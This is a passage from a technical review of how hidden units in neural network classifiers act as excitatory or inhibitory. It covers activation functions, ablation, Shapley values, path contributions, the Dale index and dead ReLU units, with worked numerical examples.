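This unit is silent when the clause is complete and active in three of the four cases where one input is missing. Another unit, with its positive weight on a different input, has to be active in the fourth.

In a network with 32 hidden units and four clauses, the positive units settled into their final pattern within about two epochs. The error was still about 55% then, and disappeared only after many of the negative units adopted the pattern in the table. (Guessing would give an error rate of 50% here, so the 55% is presumably a value of the loss.) The timing suggests that the negative units are crucial in this task, although this isn't a direct test.

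In another task, the inputs again form eight pairs, but the answer is True only if every pair has at least one member on. Most hidden units were negative and detected pairs with both members off, by computing roughly ReLU(*b* − *x_i* − *x_j*), whereas Adler and colleagues had expected them to detect pairs with a member on. A single active negative unit can make the output False. The few positive units supply a small positive signal that makes the output True when no negative unit overrides it.

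Class balance can't explain this, because about 60% of patterns were True (each input was on with a probability of 0.75), which should slightly favour positive units. The structure of the task matters more, because a single faulty pair is enough to make the answer False. The roles also depend on which answer the researchers labelled True. If they swapped the labels, reversing the sign of every outgoing weight would solve the new task, and the same pair detectors would be excitatory for True.

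Negative units seem least important in a simple vision task, which is to decide whether a row of 128 pixels contains four consecutive ones. Adler and colleagues built a decoder that used only the activations of the positive units. Averaged over 50 trained networks, it compared with the full network as follows:

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Decoder using positive units only | 6.8% | 7.7% |

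The positive units therefore carry most of the information needed for the answer. But the decoder has its own thresholds for each position in the row, so its accuracy is not what the network would achieve with its negative units deleted.

### A four-unit classifier for magnets

A small classifier from physics shows how much harder roles are to pin down with sigmoid units. Suchsland and Wessel (2018), in *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, used the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each point on a grid has a spin that points up or down. At low temperatures, most spins point the same way. At high temperatures, they are mixed. A network with four sigmoid hidden units learned to tell the two cases apart on 32 × 32 grids, with 98% accuracy. Suchsland and Wessel read the units' roles from the signs of their weights to the two class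 outputs:

| Unit | Active when the spins are | Class it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly down | Low temperature |
| 2 and 3 | Mostly up | Low temperature |
| 4 | Mixed or mostly down | High temperature |

On a grid of mostly down spins, units 1 and 4 support opposite classes. The network outputs the class unit 1 supports because unit 1's outgoing weights are about twice as large as unit 4's. On a grid of mostly up spins, unit 4 is off and units 2 and 3 support the correct class.

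The sigmoid's sign flip can change these labels. Flipping unit 4 makes it active when the spins are mostly up, and it then supports low temperature. All four units now support low temperature, while the output biases favor high temperature.

What the units respond to also depends on the training examples. The network failed on low-temperature grids split into one region of up spins and one of down spins. Suchsland and Wessel then trained a network with 16 hidden units on data that included many such grids. It reached about 97% accuracy, and its incoming weights formed crossed vertical and horizontal stripes. Except on strongly magnetised grids, its activations were no longer clearly related to the overall balance of up and down spins.

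### Tanh and ReLU units on the same task

*Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compares tanh and ReLU units in networks with one hidden layer and one output. The inputs are noisy samples around four randomly placed cluster centres. Clusters A and B belong to one class, and C and D to the other.

In the main analysis, Alleman and colleagues froze every outgoing weight at +1 or −1 and trained only the incoming weights. The experiment can therefore show what units with a given sign learn to respond to, but not how units acquire their signs. When they trained the outgoing weights too, their overall measures of the hidden layer were essentially the same.

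A unit's incoming weights change at each step in proportion to

$$\sum_i v\,(y_i - p_i)\,f'(w \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

Here *v* is the outgoing weight, *y_i* is the label (1 or 0), *p_i* is the predicted probability of class 1, and *f′* is the slope of the activation function. If a unit supports the class containing A and B, inputs from those clusters move its incoming weights towards themselves, while inputs from C and D move them away. The slope determines how strongly each input moves the weights.

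Suppose such a unit has a pre-activation of 2 on cluster A and −0.5 on cluster B:

| Activation function | Slope on A | Slope on B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.07 | 0.79 |

Only A pulls on the ReLU unit, so the gap between its responses to A and B widens. B's pull on the tanh unit is about 11 times as strong as A's, because tanh is nearly flat at an input of 2, so the unit's responses to the two clusters become more alike.

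Training had the effect this calculation suggests. Almost all the tanh units aligned with the direction A + B − C − D, which separates the classes. Some ReLU units did the same, but others came to respond mainly to one cluster. The class was easy to decode from either kind of hidden layer. Groupings the network had not learned, such as A and C against B and D, became easier to decode from the ReLU units during training and harder to decode from the tanh units.

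An excitatory ReLU unit may therefore detect only part of its class. The two-class theorem of Min, Mallada and Vidal rules this out only when inputs of the same class are positively correlated, and randomly placed clusters are usually close to orthogonal.

The difference between tanh and ReLU networks also depends on how the clusters are arranged and how noisy the training inputs are. If clusters A and B lie at opposite corners of a square and C and D at the other two, the task is XOR, and both tanh and ReLU units respond to individual clusters. If the clusters are moved slightly from these positions, tanh units respond to whole classes, while ReLU networks change more gradually. Noisier training inputs make tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

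Alleman and colleagues also tested whether tanh and ReLU networks differ because tanh is flat at both ends or because it is symmetrical around zero. They clipped the ReLU at 1, which made it flat at both ends but still asymmetrical around zero, and the resulting networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect, so flatness at both ends seems to be the main cause.

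The clipped ReLU also allows a sign flip like the sigmoid's, because clip(*z*) = 1 − clip(1 − *z*). So clipping, which makes units respond to whole classes, also makes their excitatory and inhibitory labels a matter of convention.

In a version with two outputs, Alleman and colleagues gave each cluster a different pair of labels. About half of the hidden units had nonzero weights to both outputs. With ReLU, each of these units responded mainly to the cluster whose labels matched the signs of its two outgoing weights. These random signs thus determined which cluster each unit detected.

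The activation function may also affect how many units have a role. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, define a unit's code as the set of classes that activate it. Large groups of units shared each code in their sigmoid networks, while only a small subset of units had a code in their ReLU networks. With three classes, some sigmoid units were active for two classes and inactive for the third, like unit Q in the four-unit example.

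Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory predicts that units in a sigmoid network form distinct groups, with each unit's outgoing weights taking one of a few combinations. In a linear network, the weights follow a continuous bell curve, so any division into types would be arbitrary. However, they analysed very wide networks and sampled weight settings that fit the training data instead of using ordinary gradient descent, which might find different solutions.

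### Two groups with the same outgoing weight

Hidden units can also form groups without differing in the signs of their outgoing weights. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, trained a network with 30 hidden units to distinguish two kinds of random signal, each a row of 50 numbers. Numbers resemble their neighbours over about 7.5 positions in the smooth class and about 2 in the rough class. The activation function, based on the error function erf, is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, much like tanh.

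After training, 15 units were "localised", with large incoming weights in only one part of the row. The other 15 were "oscillatory", with weights that alternated in sign along it. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) had found the same split in a network with 100 hidden units that classified two-dimensional images, described in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*. When they replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels, the units still formed two equal groups, but none were localised.

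Mele and colleagues fixed every outgoing weight at the same positive value, about 0.18, and trained only the incoming weights and biases, so these groups are not excitatory and inhibitory units in the usual sense. Going by the sign of the outgoing weights, all 30 units would be excitatory for the smooth class, whose target output is +1. But activations can be negative, so the units can still push the output in either direction.

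The biases may explain how the two kinds of unit affect the output. Localised units have negative biases. If one has a bias of −1 and its weighted inputs roughly cancel on a rough signal, its activation is −0.68. On smooth signals, nearby numbers have similar values, so the weighted inputs might sum to +3 or −3, and the average activation is only −0.02. Localised units would therefore lower the output mainly on rough signals. Oscillatory units have positive biases, and their alternating weights cancel smooth signals, so they would raise the output mainly on smooth signals.

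Either group can distinguish the classes without the other, but only after the output bias is refitted. Mele and colleagues refitted it because removing half of the units otherwise lowers accuracy to about 50%, with almost all the outputs on the same side of zero. The original network relies on both groups to keep its threshold in the right place.

The main aim of their study was to choose which units to keep without looking at labels or outgoing weights. They reduced each activation to its sign and counted how often each pattern of 30 signs occurred. If someone keeps only some of the units, several full patterns become indistinguishable. The "mapping entropy" measures the information lost when one treats those patterns as equally likely:

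$$S = \sum_\phi p(\phi)\,\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar{p}(\phi)}$$

Here *p*(φ) is the actual frequency of a full pattern, and *p̄*(φ) is its frequency reconstructed from the remaining units. A lower value means these units preserve more of the original information.

The best subset of 15 units changed during training. After 100 epochs, keeping only the localised units gave a mapping entropy of about 0.26, compared with 0.31 for the oscillatory ones. After 1,000 epochs, the localised units gave about 0.38 and the oscillatory ones between 0.31 and 0.33. Mixed subsets were generally worse than subsets dominated by one group.

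The selected subsets usually classified better than random subsets of the same size, especially when Mele and colleagues kept only 8 or 12 units. With 22 units, the two performed almost equally. The pattern was similar in a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Mapping entropy therefore helps identify which units to keep, but it does not measure excitation or inhibition, and a group's rank can change as training continues.

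### Units that work in opposing pairs

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How and what to learn*, also sort hidden units into types, which they call "modes". They multiply the weights along each path from an input pixel through a hidden unit to an output. They then determine the unit's mode from the signs of these products and from how the unit's total input effect ranks the training samples.

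In one task, three images show a circle in the same place with a brightness of 1, 2 or 3, and each image is its own class. The background is always −1, so it can serve as a bias. The image with brightness 2 is the difficult one because no single tanh unit can contribute more to its class on that image than on the other two. A unit's contribution to a class can only rise or only fall as the circle gets brighter.

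Two units with opposite modes can do it together. For example, one unit might compute tanh(4(*e* − 1.5)) and the other tanh(4(2.5 − *e*)), where *e* is the brightness and both outgoing weights are 1:

| Brightness | Rising unit | Falling unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.96 | +1.00 | 0.04 |
| 2 | +0.96 | +0.96 | 1.93 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

The two units cancel each other on the dimmest and brightest images and reinforce each other on the middle one. If the units were linear, their sum would be the same for all three images. Feng and colleagues found such pairs in the trained network, along with units that lowered the middle class's output on every image.

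A mode is not the same as a role. Each unit in the pair raises the output on two images and lowers it on the third, so neither is simply excitatory or inhibitory. Modes do have an advantage for tanh networks because a sign flip does not change them.

Some of the units' specialisation probably comes from the training method. Feng and colleagues changed one weight at a time at random and kept the change if it reduced the cost. Their cost function required each output to reach an exact target, *d* for the correct class and −*d* for the others. In a simpler task, where the images showed circles in different places, one kind of unit was enough to classify them, and "auxiliary" units helped the outputs reach their targets. Cross-entropy doesn't set exact output targets, so a network trained with it might have less need for auxiliary units.

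The evidence for opposing pairs is weaker in handwriting networks. Feng and colleagues trained a network with 600 hidden units on ten images, one of each digit, and grouped the units by the image for which each contributed most to a given output. With a target of 30, the largest group for every digit favoured the correct image. With a target of 75, this held for only five of the ten digits, which they attribute to units working in combination. They also trained networks on 600 digit images, and tanh units gave about 8% better test accuracy than linear ones, which shows that nonlinearity helps but not that opposing pairs are the reason.

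### How far the results carry over to larger classifiers

Alleman and colleagues also ran their comparison on larger networks, including ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. They used two collections of photographs, each with ten classes that they merged into five labels. The activation function had the same kind of effect in every case, though the size of the effect varied. This is good evidence that the choice of activation function matters beyond toy tasks.

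Measures that describe a whole layer give weaker evidence about individual units. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky illustrate this with two extreme cases. In one, each class activates only one unit. In the other, each class activates half of the units. A common measure of similarity between activations gives the same result for both, apart from overall scale, even though the first layer is almost entirely silent and the second has no silent units.

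Incoming weights are also much easier to read when each input is meaningful on its own. Adler and colleagues tested this by mixing the 16 on/off inputs with a fixed random matrix before they reached the hidden layer. The incoming weights then looked random, but multiplying them by the mixing matrix restored the patterns of positive and negative witnesses. Nobody knows the equivalent matrix for the deeper layers of an image classifier. Researchers can still read the sign of a unit's weight to a logit there, but they can't so easily tell what the unit detects.

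Crowding makes this harder still. In the experiments with four-input clauses, a positive unit detects a clause best when all four incoming weights are positive. But about half of its weights must be negative, or it could not tell a complete clause from four inputs that belong to different clauses. Adler and colleagues estimate that the average number of positive units available to detect each clause is at most about

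$$\frac{H \times N}{16K}$$

where *H* is the number of hidden units, *N* the number of inputs and *K* the number of clauses. With 32 of each, the limit is 2, almost exactly what they found in trained networks. Errors began to appear at around this point. As they added more clauses, the incoming weights of both positive and negative units came to look more like random ones, although about half of the outgoing weights were still positive.

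## What happens when units or signed weights are removed

A researcher can predict what a unit does from its weights, then test the prediction by removing, or ablating, the unit. This means fixing the unit's activation at a constant value, running the same inputs through the network again and comparing the outputs. Removing a unit that excites a class should lower that class's logit relative to the others, and removing a unit that inhibits the class should raise it.

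### Setting a unit to zero or to its mean

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a constant, usually either zero or the unit's average activation over a sample. Zero ablation shows what the network would do if the unit contributed nothing, while mean ablation shows what the network would do if the unit kept contributing its average amount but stopped responding to the input.

These can give quite different impressions of the same unit. The table shows the probability of class 1 in the four-unit example, with output biases of zero:

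| | Average class-1 input | Average class-2 input |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 95% | 2.5% |
| P set to 0 | 30% | 2% |
| P set to its mean, 0.73 | 64% | 8% |
| Q set to 0 | 96% | 38% |
| Q set to its mean, 1.17 | 76% | 7% |

Zero ablation makes Q look essential on class-2 inputs, where class 1 now gets the highest probability, and irrelevant on class-1 inputs. Under mean ablation, the network still does not predict class 1 on class-2 inputs, and the larger loss is on class-1 inputs. The results differ because Q subtracts 1.40 from the class-1 logit on average. Mean ablation keeps this average and removes only the variation around it, while zero ablation removes both.

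For a unit that feeds directly into the logits, zero ablation subtracts exactly the unit's contribution from each logit, and mean ablation subtracts the mean-subtracted contribution. Once those contributions have been computed, ablating the unit reveals nothing new about the logits. Ablation is more informative about accuracy and units in earlier layers.

Mean ablation is safer than zero ablation for sigmoid units, because its effect stays the same if someone rewrites a unit with its signs flipped. In the earlier sigmoid example, zero ablation lowers the logit by 1.8 in one version of the unit and raises it by 0.2 in the other.

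The drawback of mean ablation is that the mean may be a value the unit hardly ever takes. Q's activation is usually either about 0.1 or above 1.5, so fixing it at its mean of 1.17 can give later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Zero is at least a normal output for most ReLU units.

### Redundant units and cancelling paths

Removing units one at a time can miss units that matter. Suppose two identical units replace P, each with half of P's outgoing weights. If either one is removed, the network still assigns an average class-1 input a 75% probability of being class 1, so accuracy after single removals would suggest that neither unit matters. Removing both lowers the probability to 30%, and the network misclassifies the input.

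The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by measuring a unit's effect in many partly dismantled versions of the network. If *V*(*S*) is the network's performance when only the units in the set *S* are working, and *n* is the number of units, the value of unit *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set of units that excludes unit *j*. It equals the average improvement from restoring unit *j* when the units are restored one by one, taken over every possible order. With everything else in place, whichever of the two copies of P is restored first corrects the answer and the other adds nothing, so each copy gets half the credit. The values of all the units add up to the difference in performance between the complete network and one with every unit removed.

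In a layer of 200 units, each unit has 2¹⁹⁹ such sets, or about 8 × 10⁵⁹, so in practice the average has to be estimated from a sample. Averaging makes no difference if *V* is a logit and the units feed directly into it, because their contributions add up and a unit's effect is the same whichever other units are missing. It does matter when *V* is accuracy or the units are in an earlier layer, because the units then interact.

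Removing a single unit can also have no effect because the unit's paths to the output cancel. Unit A from the earlier example raises the class-1 logit through one later unit and lowers it through another. When A's activation is 3, one path adds 6 to the logit and the other subtracts 6. Removing A therefore leaves the logit unchanged, even though A is highly active and either path alone would have a large effect.

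Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found something close to this in a trained network. Their method calculates the contribution of each path from input to output by multiplying the slopes along the path and adding up the results as the input changes from a baseline to its actual value. The contributions of all the paths through a unit add up to the unit's conductance, so the method splits that earlier measure among paths without changing the total.

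One study examined an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and an accuracy above 95%. It selected a unit in the first hidden layer that is active on at least 30% of images and matters to the correct logit overall. On images of other digits, this unit consistently lowers the score for 3. On images of a 3, it is still active but has almost no effect on that score.

The unit has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to each logit. On images of a 3, the positive and negative paths to the logit for 3 almost exactly cancel. Their totals are about as large as when the unit's net effect is strongly positive (the logit for 9) or strongly negative (the logit for 8). Liu and colleagues call the unit "silent", but its activation is high, so it isn't near-silent in the sense used here.

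They conclude that excitation and inhibition are "properties of paths, not units". This is a fair description of early layers, although one unit chosen for its unusual behaviour doesn't show how common such cancellation is. The distinction between paths and units disappears in the last hidden layer, because each unit there has exactly one path to each logit.

Liu and colleagues also compared their measure with removal in a small network with four paths. The contribution they measured for each path equalled its Shapley value, but the effect of removing that path alone from the complete network did not. They also note that when one attention head (a component that moves information between words) is removed from a language model, other heads often compensate. A small effect after a single removal is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

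### What removing units does to trained classifiers

Morcos and colleagues showed in 2018 that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts the damage from removing it. Meyes and colleagues (2020) examined the same question for individual classes in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*. They trained three copies of a network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. The network had three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, all with ReLU.

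They removed units by setting their incoming weights and biases to zero, which fixes a ReLU unit's output at zero (a sigmoid unit's would be fixed at 0.5). In each layer, they removed a random selection of units, repeated this many times and averaged the change in accuracy for each class. Removing a few units had little effect on accuracy. Removing more lowered accuracy much more for some classes than for others. On MNIST, accuracy fell most for the digit 7 and least for the digit 3, although the images of the two digits were about equally easy to separate.

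One explanation is that the network uses more units for the 7. Another, which Meyes and colleagues also raise, is that it represents the 3 more redundantly, so that other units compensate for the missing ones. Removing units at random can't distinguish between these explanations. In the other two networks, the classes with the highest error rates were also the most sensitive to removal. There was no such relationship on MNIST, but ten classes is a small sample for a correlation.

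Meyes and colleagues compared three properties of single units: how active a unit is on a class, how selective it is for that class, and how much accuracy on that class changes when the unit is removed. In the clothing network, the units most selective for a class were often not the most active on it. More than twice as many units were most selective for one class of clothing as for another. They conclude that none of the three properties alone establishes a unit's importance.

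After removal from the first layer of the Japanese character network, the classes remained about as well separated in the hidden layers as before, and separation got noticeably worse only in the output layer. Meyes and colleagues suggest that a small distortion grew from layer to layer. It is also possible that most of the information survived but the later weights, fitted to the intact network, no longer mapped it to the correct classes.

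Inferring roles from class accuracies also requires checking which classes the misclassified inputs are assigned to. Removing P makes the network misclassify class-1 inputs. Removing Q leaves the accuracy on class 1 unchanged but makes the network assign inputs from the other classes to class 1.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the hidden units of MNIST classifiers of various sizes, measuring performance by overall accuracy and by accuracy on each digit. They trained the networks with no regularisation, an L1 penalty (on the absolute values of the weights) or an L2 penalty (on their squares), and all the networks were over 90% accurate.

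With 200 hidden units and ten training runs for each scheme, they removed either the 40 units with the highest values or the 160 with the lowest:

| Training | Without the top 40 units | Without the bottom 160 units |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | Accuracy falls to chance level | No effect |
| No penalty | Accuracy falls to 50% | Slight fall |

The effect of removing the top 40 was stronger with L1 than with L2. A modest change in training therefore determines whether classification depends almost entirely on a fifth of the units or is spread across most of them. The other 160 units may still carry information about the digits, even though accuracy fell to chance. Removing 40 important units at once shifts all the logits, and the output biases, which were fitted to the complete network, may no longer suit the remaining units. Mele and colleagues had to refit the bias for this reason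 when they removed half of their units.

In the regularised networks, a few units contributed a lot to several digits. Without regularisation, the contributions were more even, and some units helped with certain digits but had negative values for others. Dixit and colleagues describe this as a suboptimal allocation of functions. That may be right, but useful inhibitory units would also produce negative values. For example, averaged over the cases where P is working and where it isn't, Q lowers the probability of class 1 by about 2 percentage points on an average class-1 input and by about 33 on an average class-2 input. Q therefore has a slightly negative value for recognising class 1 and a large positive value for keeping other inputs out of class 1.

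The errors a network makes after a unit is removed should show whether the unit's negative values reflect waste or inhibition. Removing a wasteful unit would improve accuracy on some digits and do little harm to the rest. Removing an inhibitory unit would help the network recognize a particular digit, but would also make it misclassify more images of other digits as that one.

The size of a unit's weights didn't always indicate its importance. In unregularised networks with up to about 50 hidden units, roughly the minimum for the task, a unit's average absolute weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. The correlation rose in larger networks and was high under L1 regularisation at every size. Dixit and colleagues suggest that in a network with no spare units, all of them contribute, so there is little difference in importance for weight size to reflect. They also found that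 similar digits relied on the same units, with heavy overlap between 4 and 9, and that recognising 9 used more units than recognising 1.

Melander and colleagues also removed channels from ResNet-50, choosing them by their contributions to one class. They used a sparse autoencoder, without giving it the class labels, to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and then matched each group to the class it followed most closely. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels left a network that could recognise black widows and little else.

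Across all 1,000 classes, Melander and colleagues could disable a class with fewer removals when they grouped channels by contributions rather than by activations. This is good causal evidence that deep classifiers have channels that support particular classes, and that contributions are better than activations for finding them. It provides no causal evidence about inhibition, because the researchers built the contribution-based groups from positive contributions only.

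### Removing positive and negative weights separately

Removing a unit removes both its positive contributions to some class scores and its negative contributions to others. To separate these effects, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce (2026), in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, removed only weights of one sign. Their networks were trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

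The details and figures for the weight-removal procedure come from an automated summary on PaperNotes, so they are less certain than the main findings. For a given class, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce sort the positive weights by size and set the largest to zero until they have removed a chosen fraction of the total. With positive weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a fraction of one half, they would remove the 4 and the 3. They do the same for the negative weights, and gradually increase the fraction from 0 to 1.

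At each step, a search adjusts the input of an image generator to find images that give the class the highest possible score, keeping the changes that raise it. The search produces 20 images per condition for each of 100 classes. Other networks then measure how much these images differ from those of the intact network, and an object detector checks whether the new images still contain an object.

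Removing positive weights destroyed the object in the image and its coarse structure. Removing negative weights left the object recognisable and mainly changed the background textures. PaperNotes reports a ratio of about one positive weight to one negative weight, so the number of weights doesn't explain the difference.

However, part of the asymmetry follows from the method. ReLU activations are never negative, so a negative weight can only lower a score. Removing a negative weight therefore can't reduce the highest score any image can reach, and removing a positive weight can't increase it. An image that maximises a score also tends not to activate the negatively weighted units, so removing their weights has little effect on that image, just as removing Q has little effect on class-1 inputs.

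It is therefore unsurprising that negative weights matter less to a class's ideal image. The finding that they relate to backgrounds is more interesting, because the method does not require it.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also found a clearer split in adversarially robust networks, which are trained to withstand tiny input changes designed to cause errors. According to PaperNotes, removing these networks' negative weights often turned the background white. Across networks, the images changed more as robustness increased, but with 70% of the total weight removed, the correlation was nearly the same for positive weights (−0.51) and negative weights (−0.52). This suggests that robust networks are more sensitive to weight removal in general, and doesn't by itself show a sharper division between the signs.

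The split also persisted in networks that learned their features without labels. These networks were trained with SimSiam, which teaches a network to produce similar representations for two altered versions of the same image. The effect was slightly weaker than with labels, but it means that the split can arise without training a network to tell 1,000 named classes apart.

The split disappeared with activation functions that can output negative values. In tanh networks, removing positive weights changed the images about as much as removing negative ones. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce therefore connect the split to rectification, in which the ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

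The sign flip for tanh units gives a simpler reason to expect this result. Random starting weights are equally likely to produce either version of a unit, and ordinary training treats the two identically. The positive and negative weights to a class are therefore arbitrary halves of the same population, so on average they must carry the same kind of information. The tanh result is a useful check on the measurements, but the split would have vanished in tanh networks whatever negative weights do in ReLU networks.

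### The Dale index and the softmax shift

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also measured how consistent the signs of the weights are, using a "Dale index" named after the biological principle. PaperNotes gives it as

$$D = \max(p_+,\, p_-)$$

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of a channel's output weights that are positive and negative. An even split gives 0.5, and weights that all have the same sign give 1. The index starts near 0.5 with random weights and rises during training. Networks with a higher average index in the output layer were more accurate on ImageNet.

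Dale's principle concerns the connections that leave a neuron, so the natural version for a classifier uses the weights from one hidden unit to all the classes. Adding the same amount to each of those weights changes no prediction, as the softmax shift showed, but it can change the index:

| Unit | Outgoing weights | Dale index |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5, −0.5, −0.4 | 0.67 |
| P, with 0.6 added to each weight | 2.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 1 |
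| S | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | 1 |

The two versions of P behave identically, and S gets a perfect score although it has no effect on any prediction. Adding a large enough amount to every unit's outgoing weights would give any softmax classifier an output-layer index of 1. Calculating the index for each class instead of each hidden unit doesn't help, because the weights into each class would all be positive too.

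The correlation with accuracy could still be real. Weight decay gradually brings the sum of a unit's class weights close to zero, so many trained networks are probably already near the centred version. But in the centred version, the index measures something else. Under the pattern that Min, Zhu and Vidal derived, a unit that supports one class out of 1,000 has one large positive weight and 999 small negative ones. Its index is 0.999, and it would count as inhibitory because most of its weights are negative, although its main effect is to excite one class.

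A high index in the output layer might therefore mean that each unit supports only a few classes, not that the network has separate excitatory and inhibitory populations. More accurate networks also tend to differ in architecture and training. PaperNotes mentions that VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, have a higher index with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Recomputing the index from centred weights and comparing it with the number of classes each unit supports would help separate these explanations.

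The removal results for the output layer face the same objection. Q's outgoing weights are −1.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and adding 1.5 to each changes no prediction. Setting the weight to class 1 to zero then has opposite effects in the two versions:

| Version of Q | Weight to class 1 minus the average of the other two | After setting the weight to class 1 to zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2, 0.5, 0.6 | −1.75 | −0.55 |
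| 0.3, 2.0, 2.1 | −1.75 | −2.05 |

Removing the weight weakens Q's inhibition of class 1 in the first version, where the weight is negative, but strengthens it in the second, where the weight is positive. Removing a whole unit avoids this problem because anything added to its weights is removed too. Even before anything is removed, the image that maximises a raw logit may differ between two networks that always make the same predictions.

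The effect on the findings depends on how far the networks' raw weights are from centred. If weight decay has removed most of the difference between raw and centred weights, large weights will usually keep their sign after centring, and the procedure removes the largest ones first. Repeating the experiment with centred weights, and maximising the difference between one logit and the average of the others, would show how large the effect is.

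The objection doesn't apply to two other parts of the study. In the middle layers, no softmax follows directly, and rewriting the network almost never changes the signs of weights leaving ReLU units. The channels in these layers with the most consistently positive weights responded to compact, object-like features, while those with the most consistently negative weights responded to features spread across the background.

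Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also recorded neurons in three areas of the monkey visual cortex and fitted linear models that predicted their firing from the activations of an image classifier. Adding a constant to the weights would change the predicted firing rates, so the signs have a definite meaning. Removing positive weights again changed the preferred images more than removing negative ones. When they cleared the background around a neuron's preferred feature, the neuron responded more strongly, as expected if the background had been inhibiting it. These results add support to the link between negative weights and context suggested by the output-layer experiments, though the weights here belong to a fitted model and are not synapses.

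### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Removing a unit's negative weights visibly changes its output when an image contains both content that excites the unit and content that inhibits it. The unit's ideal image contains little that inhibits it, so removing the negative weights has little effect. When an image contains only inhibitory content, a ReLU unit outputs zero with or without those weights.

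Liu and colleagues cite a unit that shows how this works: a car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Wheels at the bottom and windows at the top excite it, and the same features in the opposite positions inhibit it. Suppose the excitatory weights are 2, the inhibitory weights are −3 and the bias is −1:

| Features in the image | Activation | Activation without the negative weights |
|---|---|---|
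| Wheels at the bottom, windows at the top | 3 | 3 |
| The same, plus windows at the bottom | 0 | 3 |
| Only windows at the bottom | 0 | 0 |

The weights and bias are invented, but the pattern is general. The negative weights stop the detector from responding to, say, a building with a row of bicycles in front of it, and only the second image shows this effect. Without negative weights, nothing added to a picture could switch the detector off. Wang, Powell and colleagues proved the corresponding limit for whole networks without negative weights.

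A reverse test leaves the network intact and adds inhibiting content to the image. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes such a test for units that respond to the absence of something. It adds patches to the 100 images that activate a unit most, and compares the effect of random patches with that of the patches that activate the unit least.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that the main purpose of inhibition is to stop features from activating by mistake. They note that about half of the weights in a typical deep network are negative, yet accounts of how a network builds its features usually list only the parts that excite them, describing a rabbit detector, for example, as a combination of detectors for legs, ears and eyes. They also argue that the ReLU makes inhibition fundamentally different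 from excitation, although researchers who consider inhibition often treat it as a mirror image of excitation and look for the images that inhibit a unit most. They propose that each feature has an "inhibitory surround", a range of inputs that would activate it by mistake if they were not inhibited, and that this allows a network to build many selective features from shared parts.

They report that removing inhibitory connections supports this account, but their conference abstract gives no effect sizes. It follows from arithmetic that negative weights can prevent false activations, but it is still not known how many of the negative weights in a trained classifier do so on the images it is likely to be given.

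## Why units fall silent and whether they can be spared

Researchers also remove silent units, usually to make a network smaller. Removing a unit that outputs zero on every input cannot change the network's answers. But people use "silent", "dead" and "dormant" for several kinds of unit, and removing some of them can change the answers. The table compares four invented units, each with an outgoing weight of 2 to one class and 0 to all the others.

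| Unit | Activation | Largest contribution to the class's logit | Effect of setting the unit to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU | 0 on every input | 0 | None |
| Weakly active ReLU | 0.003 on every input | 0.006 | Almost none |
| Rarely active ReLU | 3 on one input in 1,000, otherwise 0 | 6 | Can change the answer on those inputs |
| Saturated tanh | −1 on every input | −2 | Raises the logit by 2 on every input |

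The weakly active and rarely active units have the same mean activation, 0.003, so the dormancy score can't tell them apart.

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the score also misses saturated tanh units, even though these no longer respond to their input.

### How a ReLU unit dies

A single training step can make a ReLU unit output zero for every input. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 0.3, a bias of 0.1 and one input, *x*, which ranges from 0 to 2.

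1. On a training example with *x* = 2, the pre-activation is 0.7, so the unit is active.
2. The unit supports a wrong class on this example, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation is 0.8. The gradient is then 1.6 for the weight and 0.8 for the bias.
3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and the bias to 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.
4. The pre-activation is now −0.5*x* − 0.3, which is negative for every *x* from 0 to 2.
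5. ReLU is flat for negative values, so the gradient for the weight and the bias is zero on every training example, and the unit stays off.

With a learning rate of 0.05, the same step would leave a weight of 0.22 and a bias of 0.06, and the unit would still be active.

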